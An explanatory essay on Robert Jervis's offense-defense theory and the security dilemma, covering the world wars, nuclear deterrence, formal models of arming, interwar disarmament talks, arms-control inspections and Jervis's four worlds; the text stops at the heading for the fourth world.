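Jervis names geography and technology as the main influences on the balance between offense and defense. Any ground that is slow or dangerous to cross favors the defender, who usually fires from shelter while the attacker is in the open. Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan for its "non-conducting" qualities because it had no railroads and few roads, which kept Russia from using its superior numbers against India. Russia valued buffers for the same reason and built its own railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's. Oceans and mountains are even stronger barriers. Jervis thinks that if all states were self-sufficient islands, most would need only a small army and some shore defenses, and anarchy would be much less of a problem.

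Commitments abroad can cancel these advantages. After the First World War, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only with an army able to invade Germany. In the Pacific, Jervis notes, American forces strong enough to hold the Philippines would have left Japan unable to secure its home islands. The naval agreements of 1922 tried to make up for the lack of a geographic barrier. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but it could have gone no further, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. The arrangement eased the problem until Japan set out to control Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in 1941.

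Technology has shifted the advantage between offense and defense many times. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, European fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them. Firearms reversed this at the end of the fifteenth century, and from about 1660 to 1740 the defense regained much of what it had lost. People at the time often cannot tell which side has gained. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that $20,000 missiles could stop $500,000 tanks, which would have made defense cheap for states that wanted only to protect themselves. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to give a verdict.

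Scholars disagree about what the offense-defense balance should include. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls offense "dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. He counts doctrine, social structure and alliances along with weapons and terrain. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports the complaint that such a broad definition makes the main claim a tautology, because it then says that war is more likely when everything that makes conquest feasible is present. Narrower definitions are easier to test but leave out factors that decide real campaigns. Lynn-Jones recommends that scholars specify which balance they mean instead of searching for a single one.

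### 1914 and 1939

Jervis's main historical evidence is a comparison of the two world wars. Bismarck's wars had surprised Europe by being quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and observers assumed that the next war would be similar. Governments therefore looked for semi-permanent allies, to avoid the mistake of Napoleon III, who had thought in 1870 that he would have plenty of time to bring in Austria. They also kept defense budgets high and raised them sharply when other states did. Jervis writes that most decision makers did not expect the war to take many lives or much money. Once war seemed likely, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain an insurmountable advantage.

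An old question is whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or only to support a weakening ally. Jervis calls the question somewhat misleading, because if attack is the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence, a greedy state and a frightened one will act much the same.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, lists repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railroads among the developments that had strengthened defenders for decades before the war. He documents how generals and politicians explained these developments away. The future Marshal Foch, for example, claimed that better firearms must help the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute,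 they fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for the tenfold increase in the defenders' fire, or for the fact that they would be shooting from cover at exposed attackers. Other officers held that high morale would carry attackers through the fire and that attacking was itself good for morale.

The war was a deadlock with horrendous casualties. Jervis argues that if both sides had known how strong the defense was, they would have run for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither would have given the other a reason to hurry. He concedes that war might still have broken out.

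Between the world wars, leaders expected the next conflict to look like the last one. Britain and France believed defense would still dominate, so they felt safe with a relaxed posture, and Britain saw less need for tight alliances. They posed little danger to Germany. If Germany had been content with the status quo, both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications. But Hitler wanted to change it by force, so Germany had strong reason to look for a way around the stalemate, which it found in fast armored attack.

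When war came in September 1939, the armies on the Western Front took up defensive positions. The Allies might have attacked successfully while the Germans were busy in Poland, but they never seriously considered it. Three months later the French prime minister described the front as a "deadlock" in which the attacker would suffer enormous casualties. Britain had already decided that peace required Hitler's removal, but the Allies had no realistic way to remove him and hoped a long war would wear Germany down. Germany's invasion of France the next year showed how effective mechanized armies could be on the attack.

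Leaders thus overrated the offense before the First World War and underrated it before the Second. Both times they based policy on what they believed, and the weapons' real effect became clear only in battle. Van Evera concludes from his own case studies that the perceived balance affects the risk of war even more than the real one does. Expecting a strong defense did relax the security dilemma in the 1930s, as Jervis says it should, but this helped little against a state that was not a status-quo power. It may have made things worse, because the Allies assumed that no sane German leader would risk so costly a war.

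### What leaders expected in 1914

Jervis's account of 1914 depends on what European leaders believed, which historians and political scientists have debated for forty years. Van Evera considered the faith in attack a principal cause of the war and called it a "cult", a word the French commander Joffre had used. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Jack Snyder traced the faith to bias within the armies. He described French offensive strategy as an "institutional defense", a doctrine that protected the army as an organization.

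Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, thought the offensive plans had better reasons behind them. France needed to be able to attack Germany to protect Russia, Russia to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, and Germany to attack France to protect Austria-Hungary. On this view, the great powers' alliances required offensive doctrines regardless of how much machine guns helped defenders, and the German plan came close to succeeding. Jervis had similarly conceded that even a satisfied Germany, with enemies on both sides and too few troops to hold off both, would almost have been forced to plan a quick victory over one of them.

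The most damaging criticism came from Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*. Drawing on newly available evidence, he argued that German leaders started the war to dominate the continent, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they neither misjudged modern weapons nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, World War I is not an example of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, although it is the standard one given. Snyder replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

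Historians have moved toward Lieber's view of how long people expected the war to last. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, counts the "short war illusion" among the myths that recent research has overturned. He writes that even the phrase about the war being over by Christmas began as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted. The German record is more mixed than either side of the older debate suggested. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, finds that Schlieffen, his students and the war ministry expected a short war. Schlieffen's successor as chief of staff, the younger Moltke, came to expect a long one and tried to stockpile supplies for it, but the war ministry stopped him. All of them foresaw terrible destruction, and none disputed the need for a strong offensive.

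Some German planners believed in attack because they thought a long war would be terrible and a massive attack seemed the only way to end it quickly. This weakens Jervis's claim that leaders expected an easy war, but it does less damage to his broader point that Germany's leaders thought it unsafe to wait. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia's growing strength would leave Germany with almost no prospect of victory, and Moltke said of war in December 1912, "the sooner, the better". This is an argument for preventive war, and it is compatible with Lieber's denial that Germany was trying to strike before its enemies did. The evidence for a panic in the last days of July is weaker than it looked in 1978.

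### Safety without defense

Jervis treats mutual nuclear deterrence as the equivalent of a defense advantage, even though nuclear weapons seem to be the extreme case of an offense advantage, since no state can stop a large nuclear attack from destroying its cities. His reason is that the victim, though it cannot stop the missiles, can destroy the attacker in return, so neither side has anything to gain by attacking.

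Jervis bases this on the earlier criteria of money and timing. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. It can then offset a rival's heavy spending on disarming it with much smaller sums, for example by protecting its missiles better, so the cost of answering a dollar, as used in the table above, is well under a dollar. Jervis put American spending on deterring a direct attack at less than one percent of national product, most of it for insurance against remote contingencies. Striking first in a crisis also gains nothing, because the victim's reply would be just as deadly. Both sides can have this security at the same time, even if their forces differ widely in size.

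DC therefore falls, because a state that arms or attacks alone cannot profit from it, and CD rises, because a state with fewer weapons than its rival is still protected. Both changes depend on the forces surviving an attack. If an enemy can destroy the weapons in their bases, the incentive to strike first returns, however frightening the weapons are.

Deterrence, unlike defense, works only if the other side believes the threat to retaliate; a fortress works even if attackers doubt the garrison's courage. States with interests beyond their own borders must therefore convince rivals that they would risk total destruction to protect those interests. They may then buy weapons to look determined, and look weak if they don't match a rival's purchases. Jervis thinks this problem is milder than the traditional security dilemma. Rivals usually judge resolve dispute by dispute, and a state is most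 likely to stand firm on what it cares about most, so both sides can be credible at once.

### Could easier conquest leave states better off?

The political scientist James Fearon has questioned whether easy conquest leads to conflict. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1995), he argued that where conquest is easy, war carries a greater risk of total defeat, which ought to make states more cautious. Van Evera answered that the logic seems sound but that very few policymakers have historically reasoned this way. Fearon also compared the theory with the record of European wars and found the support "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favor, the arrival of nuclear weapons has coincided with peace among the major powers, and states that share a border have fought each other much more often than states that don't.

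A later argument builds on Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), which models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, and the winner no longer needs an army. Peace therefore lasts only if each state keeps enough arms to deter the other, and these arms are a cost of anarchy even if nobody uses them. Fearon worked out when such a peace is possible and how attractive it is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extended the model to what happens when peace fails.

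In their simplest version, each state has resources worth 1 a year and spends a share *a* on arms. The two divide some disputed issues worth *v* equally. The winner of a war gets all of *v*, stops arming, and values the loser's resources at a fraction *t* of its own, but pays a war cost *k* every year. Next year's payoffs count for *w* times as much as this year's. If *s* is the attacker's chance of winning, peace is at least as good as attacking when

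*s* ≤ [*v*/2 + *w*(1 − *a*)] / [*v* − *k* + *w*(1 + *t*)].

A greater offense advantage raises *s* and so makes peace harder to keep, as Jervis would expect. But peace also becomes harder to keep as *a* rises, because a heavily armed peace is worth less, which lowers the right side. If *v* and *k* are each 0.2, *t* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.9, then with arms at 10 percent of resources, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 67 percent. With arms at 40 percent, that threshold falls to 47 percent.

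The lightly armed peace is worth 1.00 a year to each state, and the heavily armed peace is worth 0.70. If a large shift toward offense makes both heavily armed states attack at once, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 0.74 a year, which is less than it would get from the lightly armed peace but more than from the heavily armed one.

Bressler and colleagues prove a more general version of this in models where states choose their arms and wars unfold as a series of operations. As long as peace lasts, more offense advantage always makes states worse off, because deterrence takes more arms. Once war is the outcome, further increases tend to make them better off, because wars become shorter and states put less into them. Arms spending in war is highest when attacker and defender have equal chances, because an extra soldier matters most then. Welfare is therefore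 U-shaped, and lowest at a middling offense advantage. This conflicts with Jervis, who expects frequent, short wars to produce high levels of arms.

Easier conquest still undermines peace in the model, and the expected payoff recovers because one state conquers the other. The figure of 0.74 averages a large gain for the winner with nothing in any later year for the loser, and a government concerned above all with survival would not accept that gamble. The model also has only two states, so nobody can come to the victim's aid, and anarchy ends with the first victory. Bressler and colleagues find their best historical parallels in cases where conquest did end anarchy, such as Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states in nine years and the unification of Japan around 1600. They caution that peaceful federation would bring the same benefits without the war, and that many attackers who expected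 a quick victory got years of attrition instead, among them Japan in Korea in 1592, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980.

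## What it means to tell offensive from defensive postures

Distinguishability, the second of Jervis's variables, is whether the posture that protects a state differs from the posture it would need to attack. If the two differ, a state can protect itself with arms that are useless for an invasion, and its neighbors lose no security. With only a defense advantage, a state that arms still reduces its neighbors' security, though by less than it increases its own. Jervis therefore thinks a defense advantage can only ease the security dilemma, while distinguishability "comes close to abolishing it."

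Even when everyone can recognize an aggressor by its posture, it can still conquer its neighbors if offense has the advantage. A government with a peaceful posture today may also want something different in ten years.

### Recognition, warning and bans

As long as defense is at least as potent as offense, Jervis expects distinguishability to bring three benefits. One is that status-quo states can recognize each other, because they don't need the forces that an aggressor must buy. Governments do reason this way. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Governments also worry more about a rival's new transport route if it has no commercial value. In 1906 the British dismissed a Russian protest about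 their activities in part of Persia, saying the area mattered to Russia only if it wanted to attack the Indian frontier or make Britain fear that it would.

Inferences of hostility can be wrong, and Jervis thinks they often are, because states underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that wrongly infers hostility will arm with less restraint because it thinks it has proof.

Another benefit is advance warning. An aggressor has to buy and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise. Until such a buildup begins, a status-quo state can make do with modest defenses.

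Finally, if all states accept the status quo, they can agree to ban weapons useful for attack. In 1933 President Roosevelt told the disarmament conference in Geneva that if all nations did this, defenses "automatically will become impregnable". Jervis admits that such treaties have been rare. His examples are the naval agreements of the 1920s and the later American-Soviet treaty against missile defenses. He infers that either states are not always willing to guarantee others' security, or offensive weapons are hard to identify.

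### Peaceful states with offensive arms, and aggressors with forts

Even where the weapons differ, Jervis lists three conditions under which a status-quo state will want offensive ones:

- Offense has such a large advantage that protection by defensive forces costs too much.
- The state may need to retake territory it loses at the start of a war. It might be able to put off buying weapons for this until war seems likely, and it may need only a few, unless the invader can fortify the captured land quickly.
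- The state may have to carry the war into enemy territory, either because the enemy won't make peace otherwise or because it has promised to help an ally. After the Civil War, many American naval officers believed that the United States could bring an opponent to terms only by destroying its commerce.

Aggressors also want defenses. They may need to hold one frontier while they attack across another, and they want insurance in case the war goes badly. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French did. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once the forts were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. The forts would make it harder for France to help its eastern allies, even though they could not be used to invade anyone.

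A neighbor's new forts are not reassuring by themselves. They are more reassuring if the neighbor also lacks the means to attack, because an aggressor needs those means.

### Forts, tanks and militias

For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon is one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Military experts at an interwar conference similarly proposed treating armaments as defensive if they could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay.

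Fortifications come closest to meeting this test, but in 1932 the Germans claimed that French forts were offensive because forts built right along a frontier can shelter troops preparing to attack. Jervis accepts that forts can do this, but replies that they cannot occupy territory, and that a country defended only by forts, immovable guns and a small garrison would threaten hardly anyone. He also classes Russia's broad railway gauge as defensive, though it hindered armies moving in either direction.

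Tanks are harder to classify. They led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a concentrated French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut the Germans off. Jervis replies by asking which country would have wanted tanks if the other had none. Germany would have, because it had no other way through the French lines, but France would not have needed them. This is a better test than asking whether a defender can use a weapon, because defenders can use nearly any weapon.

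Anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack, even though they seem defensive because they are used only when enemy planes come within range. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. Unlike forts, these weapons can advance with the troops. Jervis still thinks their short range makes them more useful to a defender, and says that Israel and the United States would have been more alarmed if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. That is probably true, but short range does little to reassure a state whose rival wants only the land just across the line between them.

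Some armies are defensive because of who serves in them or supports them. A citizen militia serves for short terms, mobilizes slowly and may refuse to fight a war of conquest. The French made this argument about their own army between the world wars, and the Germans rejected it. Guerrillas usually depend on civilians who will help them only against an invader. But if a state could export guerrilla warfare, and each guerrilla tied down ten defenders, the same force would serve for attack and defense, and the attacker would have the advantage. Jervis expects the security dilemma to be especially strong in that case.

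These examples show that distinguishability is a matter of degree and depends on place and period. Jervis thinks nobody could have told offensive strategies and weapons from defensive ones in Europe for most of the years between 1871 and 1914. He finds navies and short-range air forces hard to classify in any period.

### The attempt to sort weapons at Geneva

At the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva in 1932, governments tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, moved to abolish tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas as aggressive weapons. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, supported him, according to the news report *10,000-Ton Limit*. Simon also proposed two resolutions, which he described in an account printed in Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament. They committed the conference to "qualitative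 disarmament", meaning a ban on selected kinds of weapons or international control of them, and told technical commissions to choose weapons that were especially offensive, especially effective against national defense, or especially threatening to civilians.

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the interwar disarmament talks, thought it impossible to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on "which end of it you are looking at." France's foreign minister likewise held that any weapon could serve either purpose, and concluded that the only way to tell was to inquire into the owner's intentions. If he was right, distinguishability loses most of its value, because states examine a rival's weapons to learn its intentions.

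Simon answered that although there was no fine line between offensive and defensive weapons, "all practical men and women" could classify the clear cases. Another suggestion from the period was to ask whether a weapon was more useful in attack or in defense, instead of trying to determine its absolute character.

In May, British Official Wireless' *Disarmament Overtures* described the naval experts' report as inconclusive, with the powers divided over capital ships (the largest warships), aircraft carriers and submarines. Time magazine printed an exchange in which a French delegate called the German "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, and his German counterpart asked about the big ships that had blockaded Germany in the World War. The Frenchman brought up the German invasions of 1870 and 1914, and the German suggested going back to Napoleon.

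A committee of fourteen states had more success with poison gas, but mostly by avoiding the question of offense. Its members agreed unanimously that gas threatened civilians, according to its report, the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932). Most of them also considered gas offensive, while others thought it might be just as useful to a defender. The committee saw no point in settling this, since the threat to civilians was reason enough to include gas. It unanimously condemned flamethrowers because they were cruel, and it wanted to ban incendiary projectiles except those designed for use against aircraft.

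Jervis reports that most nations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable for an attack. Defenders also need artillery, but their guns can usually be lighter because they don't have to break through fortifications. The nations' agreement supports Simon, at least for ground warfare, but it did not produce a treaty. In July the conference passed a resolution by 41 votes to two, with Germany and Russia opposed and eight states abstaining. The United Press Association's *Disarmament* reported from Geneva that Simon recommended the resolution partly on the ground that it committed nobody to anything contrary to their essential convictions.

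### The Washington naval agreements

Ten years earlier, the naval powers had done better without classifying ships as offensive or defensive. The Washington agreements of 1922 limited fleets and Pacific bases. A battleship could still serve for attack or defense, but the limits changed how far from a protected base each fleet could expect to win. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense."

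The details followed the same principle. The United States refused to limit its defenses in Hawaii because they posed no threat to Japan. Earlier, Japan had to agree not to fortify the islands it took from Germany in World War I. It could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked until 1930, and could use them to wear down an American fleet on its long voyage west.

A small difference in size could separate an adequate fleet from a threatening one. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference would enable America to attack, so the Japanese public would suspect it of wanting to. American naval officers agreed that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. Experts on both sides thus had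 similar ideas about which fleets could attack, even though no single ship was an offensive weapon. The agreements succeeded in distinguishing offensive from defensive fleets as long as both countries were willing to leave each other's possessions alone.

### Differing, visible and military

The battleship raises two further questions that are easy to confuse with whether offensive and defensive postures differ. The first is whether outsiders can see which posture a state has (observability), and the second is whether they can tell military equipment from civilian equipment.

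Any of these conditions can hold without the others. A state might have a purely defensive posture but keep it so secret that its neighbors assume the worst. In 1922 everyone could see a battleship under construction and recognize it as a warship, but it was useful for both attack and defense. Airliners of the 1930s were in full view at airports, but they might be converted into bombers. The League of Nations committee pointed out that a chemical becomes a weapon only when someone uses it as one.

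A rule that distinguishes between weapons is also of little use if soldiers can't apply it. One delegation noted that tear gas, taken by itself, did not threaten civilians in the way other gases did. The committee still refused to exempt it from a ban in war, partly because armies would find it hard to determine which gas an enemy had used and might sincerely but wrongly accuse the enemy of a violation.

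### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom use inspections to see what their rivals are doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons also sees other things, such as how to attack the base where the weapons might be. In their view, arming isn't inherently hard to observe, because a government can always let outsiders in. With good enough monitoring, the other side would discover any cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

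An agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than comply.

The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Suppose a state considers a secret weapons program that costs *e* a year and has a chance *h* of succeeding each year. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability *z*. Let *S* be the most the agreement can offer the state and *G* what the finished weapon would bring it, both measured against its position after the agreement collapses. With *w* again the weight given to next year's payoffs, the state can be induced to comply if

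*w* × [*h* + *z*(1 − *h*)] × *S* ≥ *w* × *h* × *G* − *e*.

The left side is the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends that reward, either because the rival detects the program or because the weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

With invented values of 0.9 for *w*, 1 for *S*, 5 for *G* and 0.05 for *e*, a program with a 10 percent yearly chance of success requires monitoring that detects it at least 38 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 93 percent. If inspections able to detect more than 60 percent of cheating would also expose enough weaknesses to make an attack worthwhile, a treaty could limit the slower program but not the faster one.

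Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The states could make monitoring as close to perfect as they needed. Cheating would then give a state no more of a head start than it would have had without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming by complying.

The interwar record fits this account well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. The Washington and London treaties relied on espionage and press reports instead. By contrast, a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to military ones. France wanted inspections, which Allied supervisors in Germany had shown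 could work.

Britain resisted inspection because inspectors would discover how weak it was, a weakness the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared that the French would conclude the guarantee was worthless. American officials worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines. Disagreements about which weapons were offensive were thus only part of the reason the Geneva disarmament conference failed. Even with a perfect list of offensive weapons, governments would still have had to check that others were complying with it.

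Iraq is a more extreme case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear for the regime's survival. The office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where he lived were large enough to hide weapons work. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such sites. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of letting inspectors in. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

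The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles shows how better-designed inspections can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

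The recordings from Iraq and the British cabinet papers are strong evidence because they show officials worrying about exposure at the time. The missile treaty is weaker evidence because leaders who have come to want an agreement for other reasons may also decide that inspections are less dangerous than they had thought. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important cases, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

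### Weapons with civilian relatives

Some technologies need much closer inspection than others, and some make inspection much more dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace these differences to how a technology's military and civilian uses are related. They borrow the word "distinguishability" from offense-defense theory but use it to mean how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on physical appearance, on whether developers follow the same path for both purposes, on where and how the equipment is deployed, and on how fast an owner can convert it. When a civilian program can hide a military one, monitors need more information to detect cheating.

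The other variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspections of a highly integrated technology do more harm to the state that allows them, because they reveal more than the agreement covers. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about many military drones outside the agreement, as well as commercial secrets, while an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

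Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 weapons technologies. Several changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes to compare. The table shows the pattern they found, with examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Few technical obstacles to agreement: early satellites, long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspection: warships, aircraft |
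| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Agreements on narrow limits, often with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, space technology from 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why intrusive inspection is sometimes acceptable. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspectors inside civilian facilities. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But their fears were limited to the nuclear industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

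The purpose of space technology became harder to identify over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no verification provisions. From the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and shuttles that could approach other craft in orbit for many purposes, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Armies and businesses also began to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. Three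 rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on the researchers' own judgments of whether each technology scores high or low. Only two episodes fall in the most favorable group. One of the five in the least favorable group produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though with serious verification problems. Governments have also had less time to reach agreements on drones and cyber weapons than they had on warships. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is only one influence on arms control. According to the New Books Network summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

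Vaynman's two joint articles give different explanations for why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles without inspections in 1972. Her article with Coe credits better spy satellites. Her article with Volpe emphasizes that military missiles and space rockets no longer looked alike, because the missiles had moved into underground silos while the rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. A 1971 American intelligence estimate supports the second explanation, because it separates the two programs by their physical differences. But missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart in the same years that the satellites improved, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show how much each change contributed.

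## The four worlds

Jervis crosses his two variables to get four possible worlds. The table describes each from the point of view of a status-quo state.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | World 1, doubly dangerous: the arms that protect a state also threaten its neighbors, and attacking is the best protection | World 2: arming still threatens neighbors, but only a little, so all can be fairly safe at once |
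| Offensive and defensive postures differ | World 3: a state can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may succeed; an aggressor's weapons give warning | World 4, doubly stable: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and an aggressor gives warning of an attack that will probably fail |

Jervis gives a nuclear example for each of the four worlds. The examples depend on the idea that mutual deterrence reverses the usual meaning of offensive and defensive weapons. Missiles aimed at cities are defensive, because a government can credibly threaten such a terrible strike only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. It could not use the threat to make a rival give up something the rival already holds. Anything that would protect a state's own cities from retaliation is offensive, including missile defenses around the cities and weapons that can destroy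 the rival's missiles before launch. For this reason, some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they would protect only the means of retaliation.

### World 1: missiles that can destroy each other

In World 1, a status-quo state buys the same arms as an aggressor because no others would protect it, and in a crisis it has the same reason to strike first. Jervis expects arms races, crises that turn into wars, and frequent conquests. States grow and shrink quickly, and a state that does not try to expand will struggle to keep what it has. Aggressors do well because their weapons attract no special notice and they can win quickly. In a 2011 article in GW Research, a George Washington University magazine, the political scientist Charles Glaser uses these conditions to explain how China and the United States could end up fighting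 even if both wanted only to defend what they have.

The nuclear example is two land-based missile forces that can destroy each other. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. One side can then fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of its rival's and still have 80. Doubling both forces doesn't help, because 40 missiles can then destroy 200. Each side also needs these missiles for retaliation, so owning them doesn't prove that it plans to attack.

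Jervis thinks even status-quo powers would be strongly tempted to strike first in this situation if they understood it. In the 1950s the superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles without fully seeing the danger, and he believes the decade would have been more dangerous if they had. Once they saw it, they began replacing these weapons. Doing so is probably the best course for a status-quo state in World 1, since any policy it adopts while it remains there will be a bad one. Jervis warned in 1978 that land-based missiles with several warheads could bring the danger back.

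Jervis says no historical case fits World 1 completely. Europe before 1914 comes closest, but he admits that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers got through a series of earlier crises without war.

### World 2: protected missiles with one warhead each

Now suppose each side's 100 missiles carry one warhead each, and destroying a missile in its silo still takes two warheads. A side that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 50, so striking first makes no sense. If both sides have large stocks, each can ignore all but drastic increases in the other's.

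Offensive and defensive postures still look alike, because the same missile can destroy a city in retaliation or attack a silo at the start of a war. The size of an arsenal doesn't distinguish them either, since a cautious government that wants plenty of insurance may buy as many missiles as one planning an attack.

A status-quo state in World 2 can usually be safe with fewer arms than its likely adversary. Keeping its forces small also shows that it can't or doesn't want to attack, at least for the present. It can respond slowly to a rival's purchases, so states of roughly equal power with reasonable security demands can avoid the worst arms races. It can't infer a rival's intentions from the kind of weapons the rival buys, but the amount the rival spends is some evidence. Jervis warns against relying too heavily on spending, since a heavy spender may be frightened, in which case conciliation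 would lead it to reduce its arms and confrontation would lead it to buy more.

An aggressor can prepare without revealing its intentions, but its attack will require heavy sacrifices. Jervis thinks it may still get its way on an issue that matters much more to it than to anyone else.

Jervis thinks most periods of history look more like World 2 than any other. Attacking has usually been harder than defending, but states have seldom relied on fortifications alone, and the armies and mobile guns that support a line of forts can also support an invasion.

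### World 3: submarines that an enemy can find

With missile submarines, a state needs different forces for retaliation than for attack. Jervis thought the submarines' missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, although he cites a 1977 article by Desmond Ball that argues otherwise. His main argument doesn't depend on accuracy. To make its own cities safe, a state must first locate the enemy's submarines, and for that it needs anti-submarine forces, not more missile submarines. A state that wanted no offensive capability could do without anti-submarine forces.

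Very effective anti-submarine warfare would create World 3. An aggressor could disarm its rival, but only after building a submarine-hunting force that others could recognize. A status-quo state can buy purely defensive forces and watch for such a buildup. Jervis expects stability and cooperation if the offense has only a modest advantage. If the advantage is large, even a status-quo state may attack first to avoid being caught and defeated, so crises remain dangerous.

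False alarms are also likely. A government may study how to hunt submarines to learn how to hide its own. Navies also hunt submarines that carry no nuclear missiles. Some American officials were planning for a long war in Europe, in which they would have to keep Soviet submarines from cutting the sea lanes. Jervis thought it difficult but possible to build a force that could do this without endangering the Soviet deterrent. He suggested the United States might be better off giving up the sea-lane mission to reassure Moscow.

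There is also a psychological obstacle. Governments want more than an enemy's fear of retaliation to protect their cities. A government that knows it would never exploit such protection will probably assume its rival knows this too, and will not see why its anti-submarine program alarms that rival.

### World 4: submarines that stay hidden

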